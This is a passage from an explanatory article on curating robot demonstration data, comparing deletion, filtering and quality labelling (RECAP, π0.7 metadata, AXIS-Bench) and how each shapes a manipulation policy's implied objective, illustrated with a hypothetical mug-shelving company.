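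The company can reduce that risk by trimming each recording to start once the mug is on its side, so that the policy is trained to stand the mug up but not to knock it over.

### Experiments with recoveries

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, had operators watch a robot run its policy and take over when failure looked imminent. The operator first moved the robot back to a familiar position, then completed the current step, and the episode ended there. The team trained only on the human part of these episodes, so the robot did not learn from the movements that led to the trouble.

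The backward movement undoes progress, so a filter such as SCIZOR, which removes transitions that show too little progress, might well delete it. Yet the movement seems to help. A policy trained on five hours of data hung a shirt successfully in 78.3 percent of 60 trials. Hu and colleagues compare this with 75 percent for another laboratory's policy trained on about 89 hours, although the two setups differed. In their own laboratory, the method needed at most half as much data as collecting complete demonstrations of shirt-hanging. It also outperformed a standard approach in which operators correct the robot from wherever it is, without moving back.

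The policies that recovered more often also succeeded more often, but they came from later collection rounds and had more data, so the link may not be causal. In the simulated task, the successful rollouts of policies trained this way were the longest on average. Filtering those rollouts by duration would tend to remove the recoveries.

Ordinary datasets contain few recoveries. Hu and colleagues examined 1 percent of DROID and found a recovery in 3.68 percent of the sampled episodes. Corrections, which move the task forward without moving back, appeared in 16.58 percent.

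Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *EgoRecovery*, tested recovery directly by starting the robot in a failed position. They ran 20 rollouts from each kind of start on each of four tabletop tasks, including stacking cubes.

| Training data for each task | Success from normal starts | Success from failed positions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 robot successes | 37.5% | 0% |
| 50 robot successes and 300 human successes | 45.0% | 0% |
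| 50 robot successes and 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |

Adding the recoveries doubled the amount of robot data, and the team did not test adding 50 robot successes instead. But adding 300 recordings of people succeeding by hand did not improve recovery, which suggests that more successes would not have been enough. The test was fairly easy in one respect, because the failed positions were similar to those in the recovery data. Recoveries did not take much longer to record than successes, with operators producing 49 recoveries an hour compared with 62 successes.

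Two other experiments found smaller and less certain gains. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (2026) continued training π0 for 2,000 updates, either on the original data or on a mixture that included recoveries. On the same 100 scenes, the success rate was 78 percent with the original data and 88 percent with the mixture. With the mixture, 18 scenes changed from failure to success and eight from success to failure. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one training run and has a p-value of 0.0755, so it could be due to chance.

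*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes an entry to the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition for simulated household robots. The 20,000 demonstrations contain almost no recoveries, and a single failed grasp ends many of the robot's attempts. For a task of setting up a coffee station, people took over from failed attempts and recorded 70 recoveries. A policy fine-tuned with these recoveries scored 0.367 on average, compared with 0.267 for one fine-tuned with only ordinary demonstrations. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.131).

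The competition team eventually gave up collecting recoveries for all 100 tasks, partly because the main policy closed most of the gap by itself as training continued. Recoveries may therefore help most when a policy is undertrained. They may also become easier to produce. When the team gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control of the robot, it solved every short recovery task they tried, though they did not have time to train the policy on the results.

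The measured value of recoveries in training data depends partly on the test. In a test that starts from a normal position, they matter only when the robot makes a mistake it could recover from. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) instead starts each rollout with a displaced object or a badly placed gripper and gives the policy up to 520 steps to finish. A company that never runs such a test could delete its recoveries and see little change in its success rate.

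### Keeping attempts that failed

Many recorded attempts fail without a recovery. According to the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), most robot datasets are heavily skewed towards successful attempts, and collectors often discard failures or label them only roughly. The survey recommends recording when each failure began, what caused it and what the robot did next.

Miyamoto, Suzuki and Ogata (2026), in *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?*, tested the effect of discarding failures, using 50 successful and 50 failed demonstrations of a cube-lifting task with a simulated arm. The table compares a standard imitation policy with one that learns a short code for each recording and uses the code of a successful recording at run time. Each figure is an average over five training runs of 100 rollouts each, and the row with random failures is also averaged over five random subsets.

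| Training data | Standard policy | Policy with learned codes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 successes | 71.0% | 74.2% |
| 50 successes and all 50 failures | 71.6% | 77.8% |
| 50 successes and 10 random failures | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| 50 successes and the 10 failures most like successes | 74.2% | 79.4% |
| 50 successes and the 10 failures least like successes | 70.4% | 71.8% |

Discarding the failures made almost no difference for the standard policy. This is evidence against the claim that selection sets part of the objective, at least as measured by success rates. A policy that reproduced all 100 recordings in proportion would have failed at least half the time, but the standard policy failed 28 percent of the time. This may be because many failed attempts resemble successful ones until the last few centimetres, so the policy learned much the same approach from both.

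With the learned codes, near misses helped more than failures that looked nothing like a success. But the standard deviation between training runs was often around 5 percentage points, so the smaller differences in the table may not be real.

*WorldGuide* (2026) cuts failed episodes short soon after the failure begins, because robots often keep repeating the same unsuccessful attempt and the repetition can interfere with training. This makes sense when no attempt works, but if the mug company did the same to episodes that eventually succeeded, it would remove the recovery but leave the mistake in the data.

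### Trimming idle frames

Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5, publishes its training code as openpi (2025) and added an improved filter for idle frames in September 2025. According to the guide for training openpi policies on DROID, the recordings contain many steps in which the robot does not move, partly because of the virtual-reality controls. The company found that filtering significantly improved performance and used the same filter for all its DROID policies.

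The filter finds runs of movement at least 16 steps long, or about one second. A pause of eight or more steps, about half a second, ends a run. Training examples start only from frames inside these runs.

Idle frames can teach a policy to start late or not at all. Suppose an operator waits seven seconds before moving, and the computer records 15 frames a second. The recording then has 105 frames in which the scene is ready and the robot stays still, followed by one in which it starts to move. A policy without memory receives the same image at each of these steps. It has a 1 in 106 chance of starting at each step, and waits seven seconds on average, if it copies the proportions of the recorded actions exactly, but it never starts if it always chooses the most common action.

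One developer describes a similar problem in the notes for *bussing-pi05-droid*, a π0.5 policy for clearing a table. Operators had waited an average of seven seconds before touching the controller, and the developer concluded that the frames recorded during this wait taught the arm to stand still. The developer trimmed them for the next version but also changed two other things, so we can't tell from the notes how much the trimming helped.

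The DROID filter applies the half-second limit whatever the reason for the pause. Suppose the mug company's operators stop for three seconds whenever a colleague's hand is over the shelf. The filter would remove most of the frames that show a hand and a stationary robot. It would keep the frames where the hand is arriving and the robot is still moving, and the frames after the hand has gone. The policy would then have few examples of waiting to learn from, although an example that starts just before the pause might still include the beginning of the stop.

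This follows from the filter's rule, but how a robot trained this way behaves around people would have to be tested separately. A narrower rule could remove only the frames before the operator's first movement, as the table-clearing developer did, which would cut the slow start and keep the pauses for people.

### What a success test can't measure

A recording can pass a success test even if the robot pushed much too hard. The Maniformer team compared position control, in which the arm pushes stiffly towards the commanded position, with force control, in which it gives way when it meets resistance. An experienced operator performed each task 30 times in each mode, and the team measured the peak force on representative recordings.

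| Task | Success, position control | Success, force control | Peak force, position control | Peak force, force control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 100% | 100% | 11.2 N | 12.1 N |
| Opening a door | 83.3% | 100% | 120.5 N | 34.6 N |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 80.0% | 100% | 94.4 N | 29.2 N |

A rule that accepts every success would keep 25 of the 30 door-opening attempts under position control. The peak force in the representative recording was 120.5 newtons, roughly the weight of 12 kilograms and about three and a half times the peak under force control. We don't know how much force the other successes involved. The team did not train policies on the two sets, so we also don't know whether a policy trained on these successes would push as hard.

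A policy did something similar in the simulated assembly task from Hu and colleagues. Trained on complete demonstrations, it kept pressing with excessive force until the part went in. This was a single unusual case, but the rollout counted as a success, and the success test did not penalize the excessive force.

The mug company's test has the same limitation with the glass beside the shelf. If the recordings contain only the mug's final position, no later filter can favour placements that left the glass untouched. The company would have to film the glass, or measure contact with it, before it could add this requirement to its acceptance rule.

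### Acceptance checks and operator feedback

Some companies automate the decision to accept a demonstration. Help Net Security's *X Square Robot open sources its robot-free data collection framework* describes a system in which people wear cameras and hold grippers instead of controlling a robot. Software checks that the camera views agree with the motion and removes movements that would cause a collision or exceed a robot's joint limits. The final check is to play the motion back on a real robot. X Square reports that about 85 percent of the data is usable under controlled conditions.

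These checks favour motions that a robot can perform, which seems reasonable, but they could also reject recoveries if the playback has to complete the task. A recording of someone picking up a fallen mug works on playback only if the mug falls in nearly the same way again.

Other systems try to change how operators move. Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, built one at Siemens for a humanoid robot. A vision-language model estimates how far the task has progressed, and separate software calculates four measures: how often commands come close to their limits, how jerky the motion is, how often the gripper opens and closes, and how much of the time the robot is almost still. The system converts each measure m_k into a score φ_k between 0 and 1 and combines them using chosen weights w_k:

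q = 10 · Σ w_k φ_k(m_k) / Σ w_k

The operator then gets feedback from a language model on what went wrong, when, and what to change. The team sets the thresholds for each task from expert demonstrations, so what counts as a stall or a jerky movement depends partly on the experts' habits.

In a check on 100 episodes, the system found 24 of the 28 failures and flagged two successes as failures. It also identified flaws in successful episodes, such as a handover in which both arms stretched almost to their joint limits and the left arm hovered afterwards before returning to rest. The feedback took 43 seconds, or about 20 if the analysis began during the episode, while a human expert needed 15.

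Narayanan and colleagues then tested the feedback on three novices, who each recorded 30 handovers:

| Operator | Success rate | Quality score out of 10 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 86.7% | 9.4 | 51.0 s |
| Without feedback | 66.7% | 8.2 | 45.4 s |
| Without feedback | 53.3% | 5.6 | 71.8 s |

Three people are too few to separate the effect of feedback from differences in ability. The outcome measures also overlap with the advice, because the system coached operators on the same things it scored for quality, and an episode counted as successful if it had three errors or fewer. The pilot is weak evidence that operators can learn to satisfy the criterion. The team did not train a policy on the recordings, so whether they produce a better one is still unknown.

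Feedback also makes the preference harder to detect. With a filter, an engineer can compare the accepted recordings with the rejected ones and calculate the implied reward, but feedback changes what operators record. If the mug company's operators get a stalling warning whenever they wait for a colleague's hand, they may start reaching around it. Soon no new recordings would show waiting, so there would be none to reject or restore, and the company could find the change only by comparing recordings from before and after the feedback began.

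## Keeping all the data and labelling its quality

The mug-shelving company could avoid losing recoveries and careful waits by using quality conditioning, which keeps every recording and labels its quality. Physical Intelligence trains its newer models this way. It explains on its website that training on a robot's poor attempts would ordinarily risk teaching a model to act poorly, but labelling them as poor or slow makes them usable.

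Deleting data is still common, even in very large datasets. *From Foundation to Application* (2026), which describes the LingBot-VLA 2.0 model, starts with about 90,000 hours of robot data and keeps 50,000, using a filter that relies partly on jerk.

### How RECAP labels actions

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, introduce a method called RECAP, which labels each action by whether it brought the robot closer to success than expected. People first mark every episode as a success or a failure, and this gives each time step a reward:

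r = 0 at the last step of a success
r = −C at the last step of a failure, where C is a large constant
r = −1 at every other step

In a successful episode, the rewards from any moment to the end add up to minus the number of steps remaining. The team trains a second network, the value function V, to predict this total from the camera images and the instruction. The *advantage* compares the prediction with what happened over the next 50 steps, or one second:

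A = (rₜ + … + rₜ₊₄₉) + V(oₜ₊₅₀) − V(oₜ)

Suppose V predicts that the mug robot needs 200 more steps, and one second (50 steps) later it predicts 120. The advantage is −50 − 120 + 200 = 30, so the robot is 30 steps ahead of the first prediction. If it stands still for that second and the prediction stays at 200, the advantage is −50. In practice, the team divides the values by the longest episode length for the task so that long and short tasks are comparable.

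The policy's input includes the text "Advantage: positive" if the advantage is above a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The team sets the threshold separately for each task. In pretraining, about 30 percent of the demonstration data counts as positive, and in later training, usually about 40 percent of the robot's own attempts do. The policy trains on all the data, with the label left out of 30 percent of the examples so that it also learns to act without one. At run time, the label is always positive, as it is in *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts RECAP to a different model for humanoid robots in shops.

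Amin and colleagues make an exception for corrections. When an operator takes over from the robot, every action the operator takes gets a positive label, whatever its advantage. This avoids negative labels for recoveries that move backwards before they move forwards. It also assumes that operators always correct the robot well, although Amin and colleagues caution that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality when they intervene.

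### Why a label can act like a filter

By Bayes' rule, a policy that has fitted the labelled data perfectly will choose action a with probability:

π(a | o, positive) = π(a | o) · p(positive | a, o) / p(positive | o)

Here p(positive | a, o) is the share of examples of action a in situation o that have a positive label. The formula has the same form as the weighted distribution in the derivation of the implicit objective, with this share as the weight, so the implied reward is the logarithm of that share.

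In the earlier example, operators lift the mug directly 600 times and regrasp it 400 times. Suppose 70 percent of the lifts and 30 percent of the regrasps get positive labels. That makes 420 positive lifts and 120 positive regrasps, so a robot given the positive label lifts directly 78 percent of the time. The implied reward for lifting is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If the company instead deleted every negative example, a perfectly fitted policy would also lift directly 78 percent of the time.

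In theory, then, labelling and deleting set the same objective.

### What RECAP changed

The team tested RECAP on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. They first fine-tuned the model on demonstrations of each task, then ran it on the robot, labelled the new episodes and trained it again. On espresso and varied laundry, this more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot once made espresso for 13 hours straight.

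Some of the improvement must come from the additional data. To isolate the effect of the labels, Amin and colleagues trained other policies on the same T-shirt and shorts data. One used advantage-weighted regression, which gives low-advantage actions much less weight. That policy had a reasonable success rate but was much slower than the RECAP policy. A policy trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, also achieved far fewer successes per hour. The comparison with advantage-weighted regression isn't perfectly controlled, because that policy started from a model whose pretraining had no advantage labels.

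In another test, the robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up. The shirt always started in a position from which the earlier policy often folded it incorrectly. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time. The team had stated its preference for an upward collar openly in the criterion for success. The paper attributes the result to the robot's own practice without human corrections, but its appendix lists 658 correction episodes for this experiment, so operators may have shown the robot the right fold.

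RECAP also explicitly rewards speed by subtracting a point for every step. For folding T-shirts and shorts, good demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy, so Amin and colleagues strengthened the preference for speed by raising the threshold for positive labels until only about 10 percent of the data qualified. Time limits also favor speed, as they did in robomimic. In box assembly, most failures happened because the robot ran out of time.

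RECAP's label for a careful wait would depend on what operators usually do. Suppose the mug company's operators nearly always stop for 50 steps when a colleague's hand is over the shelf. V learns to predict the delay, so waiting has an advantage of about zero. Reaching around the hand and finishing 50 steps sooner has an advantage of about 50. Asking for positive actions would then favour reaching around the hand, unless someone marked those episodes as failures. This follows from the formula, but the paper doesn't test such a case.

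### Speed, quality and mistakes as separate labels

RECAP combines speed and success in one label. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, use three labels instead, which they call episode metadata:

| Label | Value in training | Request at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Length of the episode, to the nearest 500 time steps | 15th percentile of episode length for the task |
| Quality | A person's score from 1 to 5 | 5 |
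| Mistake | Whether a person marked a mistake in that segment | False |

An episode between 1,750 and 2,250 steps long gets the speed label "2000 steps". Most of the company's robots take 50 steps a second, so each label covers a ten-second range. The mistake label applies to a segment rather than the whole episode, so a recording with one missed grasp can still provide examples of good movement before and after it. At run time, the speed label is set to a length shorter than about 85 percent of the episodes recorded for the task.

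During training, the team removes all three labels from 15 percent of examples. In the rest, it removes each label with a probability of 5 percent, so about 73 percent of all examples keep all three. The policy learns to work with any combination of labels, so the team can leave one out at run time.

The labels let the team train on data that many others would delete, including failed demonstrations and test runs of earlier models. Some of those runs come from policies trained with RECAP, so π0.7 can also copy behaviour those policies learned through practice.

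### Guidance

The team can strengthen the request without retraining. π0.7 turns random noise into a movement in five steps. At each step, the network gives a direction that makes the movement more probable. *Classifier-free guidance* calculates this direction twice, with and without the metadata, and exaggerates the difference:

direction = ∇ log π(a | o, C) + β [ ∇ log π(a | o, C) − ∇ log π(a | o, C₀) ]

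C is the full prompt, C₀ is the prompt without the metadata, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the movement a. The bracketed term shows how the metadata changes the movement, and β sets how much further to go in that direction. Ai and colleagues use β values of 1.3, 1.7 and 2.2.

The corresponding probabilities are proportional to:

π(a | o, C₀) · [ π(a | o, C) / π(a | o, C₀) ]^(1+β)

Without guidance, β is 0 and the formula reduces to π(a | o, C), the ordinary policy with labels. With guidance, it multiplies the implied reward by 1 + β. In the mug example, this makes a moderate preference for lifting much stronger:

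| Request to the mug robot | Share of direct lifts |
|---|---|
| No label | 60% |
| Positive label | 78% |
| Positive label, β = 1.3 | 91% |
| Positive label, β = 2.2 | 96% |

Amin and colleagues write the formula differently, so that a β of 1 means no guidance. If the π0.7 team used that scale, the last two rows would be 82 and 91 percent. In either version, a number chosen at run time affects how strongly the robot favours whatever the annotators marked as good.

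Amin and colleagues found that high guidance values can push movements to the edge of what the policy has learned, which makes the robot overly aggressive. They therefore relied mainly on the advantage threshold and used only moderate guidance.

### Do the labels matter?

To test the metadata, Ai and colleagues trained a version of π0.7 without it. They trained another version with metadata but without the test runs of earlier models. The full model did better than both on T-shirts and shorts, varied laundry, espresso and boxes, especially in successes per hour. It roughly matched the separate policies trained with RECAP for each task, and completed more varied laundry and boxes per hour than they did.

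We would expect a large difference in successes per hour if the policy follows the request for short episodes. But the version without metadata also can't use guidance on metadata, so some of the difference may come from guidance rather than from training with labels.

A second experiment compares labelling with deletion more directly. The team rated its T-shirt and shorts demonstrations by fold quality and speed, and formed four training sets from the top 30 percent, the top 50 percent, the top 80 percent and all of them. It trained two new models on each set, one with metadata and one without. Adding lower-rated data could make the policy worse when the model had no metadata, but models with metadata kept improving as the training set grew, even though its average quality fell.

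A team without labels could therefore be right to delete the lower-rated demonstrations, but a team with labels would lose useful data by doing so. This agrees with the earlier T-shirt experiment, in which a policy given the operators' identities did better than one trained only on the fastest operator's demonstrations. The comparison does not include random subsets of the same sizes, so it can't separate the effect of lower quality from that of more data. But at each size, the two models were trained on the same demonstrations, so the metadata is the most likely reason they differed.

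To study variety, the team did use a random subset for comparison. It removed the 20 percent of its robot data with the most diverse tasks and, separately, a random 20 percent. On short tasks for which the team had collected no data, such as pressing down the plunger of a coffee press, the model trained without the diverse data did significantly worse. A filter that removes unusual recordings could therefore make a robot worse at tasks that nobody thought to test.

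None of these experiments gave the same model different requests. If Ai and colleagues had asked it for a slow episode, or for quality 2, they could have measured how closely the robot's behaviour follows the label. The comparisons show that labels help a policy learn from mixed data, but without that test they give less evidence of how precisely a user can control the policy.

### Can an instruction override the data?

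A user can also make requests in ordinary language, and Ai and colleagues tested whether the robot follows them when they contradict the training data. In their recordings of clearing a table, rubbish always goes in the trash and dishes go in a separate bin. In a task called "reverse bussing", they told the robot to do the opposite with seven dishes and utensils and five pieces of rubbish, and gave it a point for each object it put in the requested place. π0.7 did significantly better than π0.5 and π0.6, which did poorly.

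In a related test, the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although the team had collected data only for the opposite direction. Here the robot needed both the instruction and images, generated by another model, of what the scene should look like after the next step.

These results are evidence against a strong version of the claim that data selection sets the robot's objective. If showing dishes going into the same bin in every recording were enough to set the objective, no instruction could have made the robot put them in the trash. The policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, which went for a can of Coke when told to pick up a spoon, were much more constrained by their data. π0.7's training data probably included all the necessary movements in other tasks, and its training connected them with many different instructions. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know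 which behaviour is truly new with a dataset this large.

But someone has to notice a habit before they can tell the robot not to follow it. A person can see that dishes always go in one bin and easily describe the alternative. It is harder to notice that the robot passes close to a glass because the quickest operators did. Reverse bussing was also scored only by where the objects ended up, so we can't tell from it whether an instruction can change the robot's speed, grip or route.

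### Weighting, filtering and labelling on the same data

Physical Intelligence tested quality labels on its own models and private data. *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (Yan, Gong et al., 2026) compares the three forms of curation on shared data and three models, π0.5, SmolVLA and X-VLA. Its benchmark, AXIS-Bench, uses 5,000 demonstrations that people recorded in simulation, about 35 hours in total. After pretraining on them, each model trains on 354 demonstrations of 24 target tasks and then makes 1,200 attempts. Four of Yan's co-authors work at Axis Robotics, and two of them are the first authors of the paper that introduced the underlying dataset, so they have an interest in showing that the data are useful.

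The quality scores come from two measures of progress. The *object-centric* reward is:

r = 0.8p + 0.2c, where c = 1 − tanh(5d)

Here p is how far the object has progressed towards its goal, from 0 to 1, and d is the distance between the gripper and the object. The *approach-aware* reward treats the movement before and after contact separately:

before contact: R = 0.5 · (d₀ − d) / (d₀ − d_c)
after contact: R = 0.6 + 0.4 · (p − p_c)

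d₀ is the distance at the start, while d_c and p_c are the distance and progress at first contact. The fraction and the difference in brackets after contact are both limited to between 0 and 1. Suppose the gripper starts 40 centimetres from a mug and d_c is zero. Halfway there, the object-centric reward is only about 0.05, if d is in metres, while the approach-aware reward is 0.25. At contact, they are 0.2 and 0.6.

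Yan and colleagues score each ten-frame window of movement by how much the reward changes over it. An episode's score is the share of windows in which the reward rose. A slow operator who never stops can therefore score as highly as a fast one, but an operator who waits for a colleague's hand gets a lower score. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may undervalue preparation and recovery.

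To check the scores, three people watched 50 demonstrations and marked the parts they considered unproductive. The rank correlation with their judgements was 0.612 for the object-centric episode scores and 0.526 for the approach-aware ones, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This moderate agreement covers only wasted time, because the annotators did not judge whether the robot was gentle, safe or tidy.

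The team divides the demonstrations into five equal groups by score and adds a tag, from "Quality: 1" to "Quality: 5", to each demonstration's instruction. The table compares policies trained with approach-aware episode labels to plain behaviour cloning on the same demonstrations. The last column gives the average relative gain and its standard deviation when the comparison is repeated with three training runs per model.

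| Model | Success, plain cloning | Success, with labels | Relative gain | Average gain over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 57.42% | 58.00% | 1.02% | 3.86% ± 5.83 |
| SmolVLA | 5.08% | 8.83% | 73.77% | 23.42% ± 45.42 |
| X-VLA | 25.75% | 27.83% | 8.09% | 5.62% ± 5.39 |

SmolVLA's gain of 73.77 percent is from a low base, with successes rising from 61 to 106 in 1,200 attempts. For π0.5, the labels added seven successes. Labelling did better in six of the nine pairs of training runs, worse in two and the same in one. The gains are probably real on average, but any one team could easily see no gain.

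Filtering did better than labelling on X-VLA with both rewards, whether the team scored chunks or whole episodes. Unlike many others, the study also compares filtering with random selection. Each filter kept half of the data, and the next table shows how many percentage points it gained over a random half.

| Filter | SmolVLA | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Approach-aware, whole episodes | +1.08 | +5.75 |
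| Approach-aware, chunks | +3.08 | +2.58 |
| Object-centric, chunks | +3.17 | −3.00 |

The object-centric chunk filter beat random selection for SmolVLA and lost to it for X-VLA, although it kept the same data for both. An engineer who tested only one of them could conclude that the score identifies good data or that it is worse than random selection, depending on the model. The implicit objective depends only on the data, so it can't explain why the models responded differently.

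Asking for the highest quality did not always help either. In the final stage of training, Yan and colleagues tagged every demonstration "Quality: 5", so the tag no longer separated good demonstrations from bad ones. They then tested the policies with and without the tag. In the main training runs, it raised SmolVLA's success rate by 1.92 points and lowered X-VLA's by 0.50. When they repeated the training, the tag helped SmolVLA in only one run of three, and X-VLA did better without it every time.

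In a test on a real arm, labelling the quality of demonstrations helped little. Pretraining π0.5 on 19,250 simulated demonstrations raised its success rate on ten tasks from 9.6 to 31.7 percent. Adding quality labels raised it to 32.5 percent, two more successes in 240 trials.

### Who decides what a 5 is?

Labelling data makes some preferences much easier to see than deleting it does. An engineer can read the request for a short, high-quality, mistake-free episode in π0.7's prompt, change it and run the robot again. Both Physical Intelligence papers publish their settings. Speed appears in RECAP's reward and in π0.7's prompt, so it is an exception to the premise that people rarely state their criterion as an objective.

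The quality score is less clear. Ai and colleagues describe it as a rating of how well the robot carried out the task, with 5 as the highest, but give no criteria for assigning it. An annotator who likes neat folds and one who likes decisive movements could score the same recording differently. Their preferences would influence the policy, but the score wouldn't show which preference an annotator had applied. In AXIS-Bench, a 5 means that an episode is in the top fifth for steady progress, so models trained on the two scoring systems can learn different meanings for the same requested score.

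The defaults matter too, because many users will never change them. Since October 2026, Physical Intelligence's customers have been able to fine-tune its latest models and run them on their own robots through a test version of its API. If the mug company fine-tuned a model trained with quality labels and gave all its recordings a 5, the label would no longer distinguish a careful placement from a clumsy one.

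Suppose instead that the company trains the robot on its 100 recordings with accurate speed labels, and that its annotators judge quality only by where the mug ends up. All 100 placements get a 5, so asking for high quality changes nothing. The robot brushes the glass about 75 percent of the time if the default request is for a fast placement, 49 percent of the time with no speed label, and 10 percent of the time when the company asks for a slow placement.

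The company can make that change in seconds, which would be impossible if it had deleted the slow recordings. But it has to know that speed is connected with whether the glass gets touched, and it has to accept slower placements to protect the glass. In fifteen of the fast recordings, the glass stays untouched. To ask for placements like those, the company would need someone to rewatch the recordings and label whether the glass was touched.
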